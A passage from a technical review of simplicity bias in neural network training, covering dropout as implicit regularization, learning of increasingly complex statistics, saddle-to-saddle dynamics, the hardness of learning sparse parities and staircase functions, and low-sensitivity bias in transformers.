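Rudoler and colleagues also recovered the coefficient of Barrett and Dherin's penalty by comparing single steps of gradient descent with an accurate numerical solution of gradient flow, on networks trained to recognize MNIST digits. This confirms that the estimator can detect a known effect, but not that the penalty causes good generalization.

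A penalty that reproduces the trained weights may not be the true one. For early stopping in a regression with ten weights, the true penalty is a matrix with 55 free entries, but one training run gives only ten equations. A ten-coefficient penalty fitted to a single run produced exactly the same weights as the true matrix, despite differing from it. Recovering the full matrix took runs on several datasets with the same inputs. The method's results also depend on the chosen family of penalties, penalties with similar gradients are hard to distinguish, and the effects of unfinished training can be misidentified as regularization.

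Dropout in deep networks was a harder test. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 classifiers on MNIST and fitted a ridge penalty with a single coefficient to each. In narrower networks the coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates, but the penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. For ten of the networks, they then retrained from the same initial weights with the fitted penalty in place of dropout:

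| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| Neither dropout nor penalty | 97.86% |
| Fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The fitted penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit. This is evidence against describing dropout in deep networks as ordinary ridge regression, but not against some other penalty matching it. Even in linear regression, dropout penalizes each weight by an amount that depends on the data, which ridge regression's single coefficient can't reproduce.

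## How learned functions grow more complex during training

Networks that fit low frequencies first and matrix factorizations that gain rank in stages both pass through simpler predictors before reaching the final one. Many researchers think neural networks do this in general, but they use "simpler" to mean different properties, which can occur separately. They may mean that the learned function starts out close to linear, that the network at first relies only on simple statistics of its data (such as the average image of each class), or that it starts with few active units.

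### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier accounts for as training proceeds. Comparing accuracies isn't enough, because two classifiers can be right equally often but on different examples. Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. I(F; Y) is the information that F gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the information it adds if L is already known. The difference,

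μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and both classifiers are right 80 percent of the time in each. Each prediction then carries 0.28 bits about the label. If the classifiers always agree, the linear one explains all 0.28 bits. If their errors are independent, it still explains 0.10 bits, about a third, because both predictions carry information about the same label.

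Nakkiran and colleagues trained standard networks on two-class problems, using SGD with small steps and no explicit regularization. Until a network performed as well as a linear classifier, the linear classifier explained most of its performance. In the task of telling five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the explained share at that point was 0.80, compared with 0.31 for an artificial classifier that was equally accurate but made random errors. The network then kept improving, while the amount of its performance that the linear classifier explained stayed roughly constant, even after the network had fitted every training example.

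The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network. The result shows only that the network's predictions largely agreed with a linear classifier's on images of this kind, not that its decision boundary was linear.

Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer residual network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, which were trained to imitate the residual network's final predictions. The part of the residual network's performance that each smaller network explained levelled off in turn, but the phases were less distinct for four and six layers. The six-layer network explained 0.72 of the performance at the end of its phase, compared with 0.40 for a classifier with random errors. The researchers suggest that the number of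 layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity, and leave open what the right measure is.

### From class means to higher-order statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks first tell classes apart by their means, then also by their covariances, and only later by higher-order statistics. They call this distributional simplicity bias. For images, the covariance of a class describes how each pair of pixels varies together, and higher-order statistics involve more pixels at once.

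The gradient explains why a single neuron uses the class means before it uses higher-order statistics. While the output is close to zero, the error on each example depends only on its label y = ±1, so the weights move along the average of y · x. With equally common classes, this is half the difference between the class means. As the weights grow, the covariance starts to affect the updates and turns the weights towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance within classes. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two inputs, which vary independently within a class with variances 4 and 1. The weights first point along (1, 1) and then turn towards (¼, 1), relying less on the noisier input. Fourth-order statistics later turn them further. The decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so the function does not become more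 complex even though the neuron uses more complex statistics.

To test deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built substitutes for the CIFAR-10 training set. One of them fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and draws "images" from it, which preserves only the class means and covariances. No distribution exists that adds the right third-order statistics and has no structure beyond them, so they took closer approximations from image generators. They trained a residual network on each set, from the same initial weights, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images:

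| Source of training images | Statistics matched | Steps with the same test accuracy as training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| One adversarially trained generator per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| A diffusion model | Higher-order statistics more closely | About 2,000 |

A vision transformer showed the same ordering, and so did a residual network pretrained on ImageNet. The ordering therefore doesn't require convolutions or random initial weights.

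Two networks can be equally accurate while using different information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. If a network relies only on means and covariances, changing these should change its answers, and removing all other structure should not lower its accuracy.

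Researchers edited the images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 training steps, one convolutional architecture assigned more than 40 percent of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the new class, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The researchers also removed other structure by sampling images that were as random as possible given the chosen statistics. To a person, these synthetic images look nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes. For the simplest version, the researchers drew each pixel independently from its distribution within the class. Accuracy on these simplest images peaked earlier and lower than on images that also had the right covariances. Both accuracies later fell, often below chance, as the networks came to depend on higher-order statistics.

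### N-grams in language models

The same test works for text. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token can be represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its identity. Multiplying the entry for "the" in one position by the entry for "dog" in the next then gives 1 where "the dog" occurs and 0 elsewhere, so the average of this product is the frequency of the pair. Belrose and colleagues proved that, in general, n-gram frequencies correspond to statistics of order n.

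Text can be generated by drawing each token independently at its overall frequency (unigram text) or by letting each token depend only on the one before it (bigram text). The Pythia models' loss on both kinds of text reached a low point during training between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as one would expect once the models rely on longer patterns that such text lacks.

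After that, the loss fell again. Late in training, the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, made better predictions toward the end of a sequence than at its beginning. This suggests that the model had learned to infer the statistics of the artificial text from the sequence itself. Such a model can predict bigram text well without being limited to bigrams, so low loss on synthetic data indicates a simple predictor only early in training.

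*Position* (2026) raises another possible explanation, which is that networks learn frequent patterns first, and in natural data these tend to be the ones that low-order statistics describe. The n-gram results can't rule this out, because a pair of tokens is always at least as common as any longer sequence that contains it.

### Why low order can be easier

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, explain the ordering without relying on frequency. They began by observing it in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. For about 1,000 steps, the model did equally well on real CIFAR-10 images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance.

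They then analysed a simple denoiser on data with d dimensions and two hidden directions. One has unusually high variance, which shows up in the covariance. The other has ordinary variance but a non-Gaussian distribution, which shows up only in fourth-order statistics. A random weight vector starts with an overlap α of about 1/√d with either direction. Under SGD, α grows at a rate proportional to α for the high-variance direction and to α³ for the non-Gaussian one. With d = 100, α starts at about 0.1 and α³ at about 0.001. Finding the high-variance direction takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while finding the non-Gaussian one takes at least on the order of d³. But if the data's positions along the two directions are correlated, a number proportional to d is enough for both.

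Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied an ordering that depends on the inputs alone. The principal components of a dataset are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the inputs vary along them. In wide linear networks with L layers, each early training step multiplies the weight error along component j by about

1 − ηd_j L,

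where d_j is proportional to the variance along that component. This has the same form as the kernel-regime formula, and the labels don't appear in it. The network therefore settles its weights fastest along high-variance directions, even when these are useless for telling the classes apart.

Convolutional networks learned examples in a similar order to linear ones, with a correlation of 0.85. On images of cats and dogs, the examples they learned early were mostly those that a linear classifier could recognize from the first few principal components. Hacohen and Weinshall also whitened the images, which gives every component the same variance. Linear networks then no longer learned some components before others. Different convolutional networks still learned the whitened images in a similar order, though less consistently, so principal components explain only part of this order.

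### Adding one unit at a time

Some loss curves have long plateaus separated by sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, attribute these stages to the way large networks contain smaller ones. In their theory, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

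Suppose a network with one unit has reached its best fit, where the gradient is zero, and we add a second unit whose weights are all zero. The function doesn't change. Changing any single weight of the new unit has no effect either, because its other weights are still zero, so the gradient remains zero. The small network's solution is usually a saddle of the larger network's loss, which means the gradient is zero there but the loss still falls in some directions.

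A wide network can also keep behaving like a narrow one. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. In ReLU networks, neurons with proportional weights also act as one. Training that starts with weights near zero can follow such a path to a one-neuron solution, slow down there because it is a saddle point, and then leave along a path that uses two neurons. Training stays close to these paths if some weights grow much faster than others.

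In two-layer linear networks, the data determine which direction grows fastest. As in greedy low-rank learning, it is the strongest direction, which here is the one with the largest singular value in the correlation between inputs and outputs. All the units grow along it together. Many units may be active, but they share a few directions, so the weight matrices have low rank.

In linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax, the reason is the initialization. A head's output depends on a product of key, query and value weights, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. A simplified version is

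dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.005, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller has reached only 0.0099. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the smaller would have reached 0.5. One head therefore becomes large while the rest stay near zero, which makes the weights sparse.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about plateaus, which simulations confirmed:

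| Change | Linear fully connected network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Singular values closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest initial values then tend to lie closer together.

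### Where the stages disappear

Training generally doesn't proceed in stages when the random initial weights are large, because it starts far from any path on which the network acts like a narrow one. With intermediate initial weights, the plateaus fade but the network still learns roughly in order of complexity, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out learning in this order. Networks with tanh units probably don't follow the saddle-to-saddle pattern in general. Their weights become nearly rank one at first, because tanh is almost linear near zero, but tanh neurons with proportional weights don't act as one neuron once those weights grow.

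Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyzed the training dynamics of two-layer networks only, although many deeper networks went through stages in simulations. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that when a deep ReLU network starts with small weights, the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero is biased toward low rank. In that direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times any other, so at layer 16 it is at least twice as large.

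*Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives similar stages for a model with attention trained from small weights. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the connection between saddles and the specialization of attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers. It also describes experiments in which gradual changes in many heads combined to produce a sharp drop in loss. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence that the model has just added a unit.

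### From an order of learning to a final preference

As with frequency and rank, the order of learning affects the final function only if training stops early or simple components already fit the data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a model stuck at a saddle point for too long may converge before it learns more complex features.

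A predictor learned early in training can also persist after the model fits all the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier with one input that gives the correct label except on a fraction p of examples. Each training example also has its own input, which lets the classifier memorize that example. From a suitable starting point, SGD fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still reaches an accuracy of 1 − p on new data, because memorization changes only weights that new examples rarely use.

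In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested what happens when a network does not learn its strongest components first. A simplified version of Muon makes all components of a linear network grow at the same speed, so the weakest finish growing first. The researchers gave a linear network seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output layers, all connected through a shared layer. Every combination of source and output had the same underlying task, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations.

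SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. SGD also solved the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the task. Simplified Muon did poorly on the unseen combinations and ended with a much higher effective rank. The order of learning may have shaped the final solutions, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two optimizers also differ in the norm used to measure step size.

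## Low-degree functions, parities and staircases

For functions of bits, theorists can estimate how long a network takes to find each part of its target. The estimates use the polynomial expansion introduced earlier, with each bit written as +1 or −1. For example, the function that outputs x₂ when x₁ = +1 and x₃ when x₁ = −1 is

½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃,

which has degree 2. The coefficient of each product is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that product. This works because different products are uncorrelated. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₃ gives x₂x₃, since x₁² = 1, and x₂x₃ is +1 on exactly half of the inputs.

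Each product is the parity of its bits. A sparse parity is a single product of k bits out of n, where k is much smaller than n.

### Why gradients hardly reveal a parity

If the label is the product of k unknown bits, a guess that identifies all but one of them agrees with the label on exactly half of the inputs, just like a guess that gets them all wrong. Accuracy therefore gives no feedback until the whole set is correct, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022).

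Gradients have the same problem. If a network outputs f and the loss is ½(f − y)², the average gradient for a weight w is

average of f · ∂f/∂w − average of y · ∂f/∂w.

Only the second term, the signal, depends on which bits determine the label y. It is the coefficient of the target parity in the expansion of ∂f/∂w. The squares of all the coefficients in this expansion add up to the average square of ∂f/∂w. If that average is 1, the squared signal averages at most 1/C(n, k) over the possible targets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n bits. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 of 50 bits, so the typical signal is at most about 1/140. For 10 of 100 bits, it is at most about 1/4,000,000, so a little noise in the gradient is enough to hide the target.

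The statistical-query model turns this into a lower bound. A learner in this model can ask for the average of any bounded function of the input and label, and receives an answer with an error of at most τ. Suppose the answers are those for purely random labels whenever the permitted error allows it. By the same sum of squares, at most 1/τ² parities would require a different answer, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. Finding the right one takes about

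τ² · C(n, k)

queries, which grows as n^k for fixed k and τ. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) cites a 1994 theorem of the same form for parities of any size, with 2ⁿ in place of C(n, k).

The difficulty is computational, since 20 random examples are usually enough to identify the correct parity among the 19,600 possible parities of 3 bits out of 50. A learner can also use a large network instead of many steps. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs a network with on the order of n^(k−1) hidden units whose gradient identifies any k-bit parity in one evaluation. This doesn't violate the bound, because the gradient contains on the order of n^k numbers, and each counts as a query.

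The bound doesn't cover algorithms that work with individual examples. Gaussian elimination treats the examples as linear equations and finds a parity from about n of them in roughly n³ operations, but it relies on noiseless labels. Researchers believe that if the labels are even slightly noisy, the number of operations any algorithm needs to learn a sparse parity grows as a power of n, with an exponent at least proportional to k.

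SGD also uses individual examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) describes earlier proofs that SGD can learn parities on a highly artificial network that in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. But *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with a little added noise can't learn parities in a polynomial number of steps.

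Barzilai and Shamir also object that the model allows the worst possible errors, while the noise in SGD comes from random sampling. They give other problems on which the model is too pessimistic about SGD. Their own lower bounds apply to SGD without added noise. They prove that SGD can't train two-layer networks to learn certain periodic functions, a continuous counterpart of parities, in a number of steps polynomial in the input dimension. The loss is so flat that sampling noise dominates the updates, and the weights follow almost a random walk.

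This kind of difficulty can arise without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that parity has no bad minimum-norm local minima in certain tree-shaped networks, although further progress from a partly trained point can be very hard.

### Hidden progress during a flat loss

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the n^k bound. They trained 15 network configurations on fresh random examples, with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. They also varied the loss function, the initialization and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). In every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, although the exponent increased for larger n.

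In most configurations, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Several observations count against the explanation that SGD searched at random until it found the answer. Random search would succeed early in some runs, but none of a million runs did. Repeated runs from the same initial weights took similar times even with different training examples. Wider networks would let a random search try more places at once, but beyond a certain width they stopped learning faster.

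The largest change in any weight since the start of training, by contrast, increased gradually throughout the plateau. A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 shows where the signal comes from. If the loss simply rewards agreement with the label, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of

y · xᵢ · [1 if the inputs sum to a positive number, otherwise 0].

Multiplying y by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if that bit is relevant, leaving k − 1 bits, and adds it otherwise, giving k + 1 bits. The bracket is half the majority function plus a constant, and majority has smaller coefficients on larger products, so the gradient is larger for relevant bits. For n = 51 and k = 4, it is about 0.00115 for relevant bits and 0.00007 for the others. However, it takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the sampling noise to the size of the larger gradient.

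Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that two-layer networks learn sparse parities with batches of order n^k and initial weights of ±1. The proof doesn't explain why batches of one example also worked.

They explained the plateau with a simpler network that splits the bits into k groups, each containing one relevant bit, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each group. The average gradient is zero for irrelevant weights. For each relevant weight, it has the size of the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w therefore grows as 1/(1 − t), like the attention weights in the previous section. If each group also has 100 irrelevant bits, their sum typically has a size of about 10, which drowns out w at first:

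| Time t | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

The weight has already grown tenfold by t = 0.9, but most of the fall in error comes in the last tenth of the run.

### Parities that are fixed in advance

The statistical-query bound shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, the parity of all n bits is a single function, so an algorithm that always outputs it succeeds on that target without any queries. Yet standard networks fail to learn it even for moderate n.

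Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove such a failure for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Training starts from random Gaussian weights, adds Gaussian noise to every step of gradient descent, and again uses a loss that rewards agreement. For any fixed parity of s bits, it takes a number of steps exponential in s to reduce the loss noticeably, even though a network with s + 1 hidden units can compute the parity exactly.

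The proof bounds the correlation between the parity and a unit's on-off pattern, which determines the gradient. For random Gaussian weights, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−s/4), so for s = 100 its typical size is below 0.00001. With equal weights and 101 bits, however, the correlation with the parity of all the bits would be about 0.04, so initialization matters a great deal. Shoshani and Shamir cite a 2022 result in which networks with integer-valued initial weights and a special activation function make some progress on parities.

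The theorem requires s to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the network's size and the number of steps, so it doesn't conflict with the success of Barak and colleagues on parities of two to four bits.

### Staircases and leap complexity

A high-degree term is much easier to learn if the target also contains lower-degree terms that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proved that certain networks can learn such functions in polynomial time. The standard example is

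x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first bit is easy to find, because it correlates with the label by an amount that doesn't depend on n. The second bit doesn't correlate with the label on its own, but it does once x₁ is taken into account:

| | x₂ = +1 | x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average label when x₁ = +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average label when x₁ = −1 | −2 | 0 |

A hidden unit that already responds to x₁ therefore gets a clear gradient for x₂, and one that responds to both gets a clear gradient for x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, fixing one or two bits doesn't change the average label, so the network has to find all three together.

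Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference by leap complexity. When the terms of a function are put in some order, each term adds a number of new bits, meaning bits that no earlier term contains. The leap is the largest number of new bits in any term, minimized over all orders. In the staircase, each term adds one bit, so the leap is 1. The single product x₁x₂x₃ adds three bits, so its leap is 3.

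They conjecture that SGD on fresh examples needs about

n^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step takes about n operations per hidden unit, so for a network of fixed size the total time is about n^max(leap, 2). A kernel method, which can't adapt its features, needs at least on the order of n^degree examples.

| Target | Degree | Leap | SGD steps | Total time | Examples for a kernel method |
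|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | n | n² | n³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 | n | n² | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | n² | n³ | n³ |

In one experiment with 100 bits, the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. These terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. A network with 300 hidden units learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in error. The formula predicts on the order of 10⁸ steps for this target, compared with 10²⁶ for the 14-bit product alone.

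The conjecture excludes a negligible set of special coefficients and assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows. If that number grew, a target could contain a single-bit term for each relevant bit and also a parity of many of them. Its leap would be 1, but the parity might still be hard for the network to compute after it found the bits. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with limits on the weights.

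### What changes the difficulty

Reusing examples helps with many targets. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) used 5,000 Gaussian inputs and the label z³ − 3z, where z is the input's position along one hidden direction. The label has no linear correlation with z. After two steps on the same 15,000 examples, the network had begun to pick out the direction, whereas a network trained on a fresh batch at each step learned nothing. This disproved a conjecture in the 2023 leap paper about how little reuse could help.

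Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) found in *Repetita Iuvant* that taking two gradient steps on each example makes most targets learnable in about n log n steps, but not sparse parities. The first step stores information about the labels in the weights, so the second can depend on functions of the label such as y². For instance, x₁x₂(1 + x₃) doesn't correlate with x₃, but its square, 2 + 2x₃, does. A parity label is always ±1, so its square is always 1 and carries no information.

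Changing the loss has the same limitation. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) show that some real-valued targets can be much easier to learn with the absolute loss than with the squared loss. They also find that the leap is the same for both losses when labels are ±1.

Biased inputs make parities easier to learn. If every bit has average μ instead of 0, the average of y · xᵢ is μ^(k−1) for relevant bits and μ^(k+1) for the others. With k = 3 and μ = ½, these averages are 0.25 and about 0.06, however large n is. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves that a random bias gives most sparse functions a leap of 1, and that a two-layer network can then learn them from about n² examples.

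A curriculum can speed up learning by putting the few biased examples in an otherwise unbiased dataset first. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved that about n steps are enough to learn a sparse parity on n-bit inputs if training starts with the inputs whose bits are mostly +1. With the same data in random order and noise added to the gradients, training needs at least on the order of n² steps for parities of six or more bits. The proof assumes that fewer than one example in n⁴ is biased, which for 100 bits means one in a hundred million, but they also found an advantage in experiments under less extreme conditions.

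With intermediate labels, a model doesn't have to find all k bits at once. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split a parity into a tree of two-bit parities and provide the correct answer to each during training. A simplified one-layer transformer then learns any parity in a single gradient step. This is easier because the network includes a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity.

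### Short descriptions that are hard to find

For gradient-based training, a target is simple if the network can learn it in small steps, each with a clear signal. This is different from having a short description. A three-step staircase over 50 bits is easier to learn than a parity of 3 of those bits, even though specifying the staircase takes about 17 bits of information rather than about 14, since the order of its bits matters.

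The staircase and the parity have the same degree, which governs how many examples a kernel method needs. Their average sensitivities differ. For real-valued functions, this is the average size of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients, and it is 2 for the staircase and 3 for the parity. But a seven-step staircase and a four-bit parity both have average sensitivity 4, even though their leaps are 1 and 4. Leap depends on the input distribution as well as the function, so a target can become simple when that distribution changes.

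The same difficulty affects which solution a network reaches when many fit the training data. Barak and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly on far fewer than n^k examples, with weight decay. In some runs, the networks first fitted all the training labels with a function that failed on new inputs. They learned the parity, a much shorter rule that fitted the same examples, only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

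## Low-sensitivity bias in transformers and language models

The results on parities and staircases mostly concern fully connected networks, whereas language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector and repeatedly updates it with a weighted average of information from the other tokens, an operation called attention. Researchers have mostly studied simplicity bias in transformers through average sensitivity. Average sensitivity divided by the number of input bits is the probability that flipping one random bit changes the output. This probability is 1 for parity and about ½ for a random function.

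### Transformers and recurrent networks on bits

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and update an internal memory. They first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit inputs. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were clearly more sensitive, but less so than a random function. With the much smaller initial weights that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity and differed less.

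They then trained both architectures on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. No rule predicts such labels, so the outputs on other strings depend on the learner's bias. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures but ended lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs.

On parities of 40 bits, with 30,000 training examples, each architecture succeeded where the other failed:

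| Target | Sensitivity divided by 40 | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits | 0.1 | Learned the rule | Fitted the training data but stayed near chance on new inputs |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | Struggled to fit even the training data | Learned the rule |

Transformers also tolerated wrong labels. When 5 to 20 percent of the training labels for the four-bit parity were wrong, transformers still classified new inputs perfectly. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, although some runs began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training. Transformers also generalized perfectly on ten random functions that each depended on 5 of 50 input bits, with 10 percent of labels wrong. LSTMs fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones and did poorly on new inputs.

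Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain these successes, because some tasks may suit one architecture better than the other. A recurrent network can compute full parity by storing a single running bit, but for a sparse parity it must also keep track of its position. Transformers overfitted the four-bit parity when they had only 1,000 examples, and they failed to generalize on functions of 5 out of 100 bits. Contrary to the hypothesis, both architectures did about equally well on versions of the sparse tasks with inputs of varying length, and transformers did not consistently reach lower sensitivity on two datasets of film reviews.

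### Images and text

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to real data by adding Gaussian noise to one image patch or one token's vector at a time and recording how often the predicted class changed. In the table, MRPC is a dataset of sentence pairs and QQP is a dataset of question pairs. The task in both is to decide whether the two sentences or questions mean the same thing.

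| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
| ImageNet, pretrained models | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNeXt) |
| MRPC | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The noise strength varied between datasets, so only values in the same row are comparable. ConvMixer also divides images into patches but uses convolutions instead of attention, so working with patches can't explain the transformers' low sensitivity. The gap between architectures was smaller when the noise covered the whole input instead of one patch.

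These experiments do not establish that large pretrained language models have unusually low sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues used the architecture of RoBERTa, a language model, for their text transformers, but trained them from scratch on each small dataset. The comparison of pretrained models involved only images, where the gap was less than twofold. The n-gram experiments on Pythia used pretrained language models, but tested which statistics the models rely on, not their sensitivity.

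Low sensitivity is also different from relying on few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues gave a one-layer attention model two equally reliable clues to the label: a special token, and a majority vote among common tokens. The model learned whichever rule was less sensitive to replacing a single token, even when that rule relied on more tokens. When the special token appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2, one replacement could overturn the vote but not remove all the special tokens, and the model used the special token. When the special token appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5, the reverse was true, and the model used the vote.

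The CIFAR-10 transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks under almost every kind of image corruption, including simulated weather. The architectures differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained one transformer with added noise and another with a penalty for changes in its output when noise was added to a random patch. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with noise or blur. The penalty also led to a flatter minimum. Random changes to the weights moved the output by 9.0 on average, compared with 39.2 without the penalty.

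### Why sensitive functions are hard to find

Transformers can express parity for inputs of any length. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed suitable weights by hand, but training didn't find such a solution, and a small change to one of the weights greatly increased the loss. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that any transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs must be this fragile. The argument has four steps:

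1. Attention takes averages. If it spreads its weight over n bits, flipping one of them changes the average by only about 1/n.
2. The network must magnify this small change to alter its answer. Layer normalization can do so, because dividing by the standard deviation is a large magnification if a vector's entries are almost equal.
3. For weights of bounded size, the average squared magnification must grow at least in proportion to the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). For parity, this ratio grows almost as fast as √n. For majority, whose average sensitivity is proportional to √n, it doesn't grow.
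4. A small random change to the biases just before the normalization almost always makes the entries less equal. The magnification then falls, and so does the sensitivity. A function with much lower average sensitivity than parity must disagree with it on many inputs.

As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 bits, each written as ±1. Flipping one bit changes their average by 0.002, so this change must be magnified 500 times to change the output by 1. That requires the entries to have a standard deviation of about 0.002. Random changes of about 0.02 to the biases raise the standard deviation to about 0.02, which reduces the magnification to about 50. The flip then changes the output by only 0.1.

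Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by the mean squared change in the output when all the weights move slightly in a random direction. For parity in a wide transformer, they prove that this quantity approaches at least 1 as inputs get longer, however small the change in the weights. A model that always outputs 0 has the same squared error, so a tiny change can leave the network no better at parity than that model. This also explains why transformers trained on short inputs fail on longer ones. Even if an exact solution works at every length, the slightest deviation from it fails on long enough inputs.

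To test the theory, they trained two-layer transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and input length. They kept the runs that fitted the function closely.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Increase in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation between sharpness and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | Proportional to √n | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
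| First bit | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

Sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for parity as for majority, and for parity it was already close to 1 at 30 bits. In runs with 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

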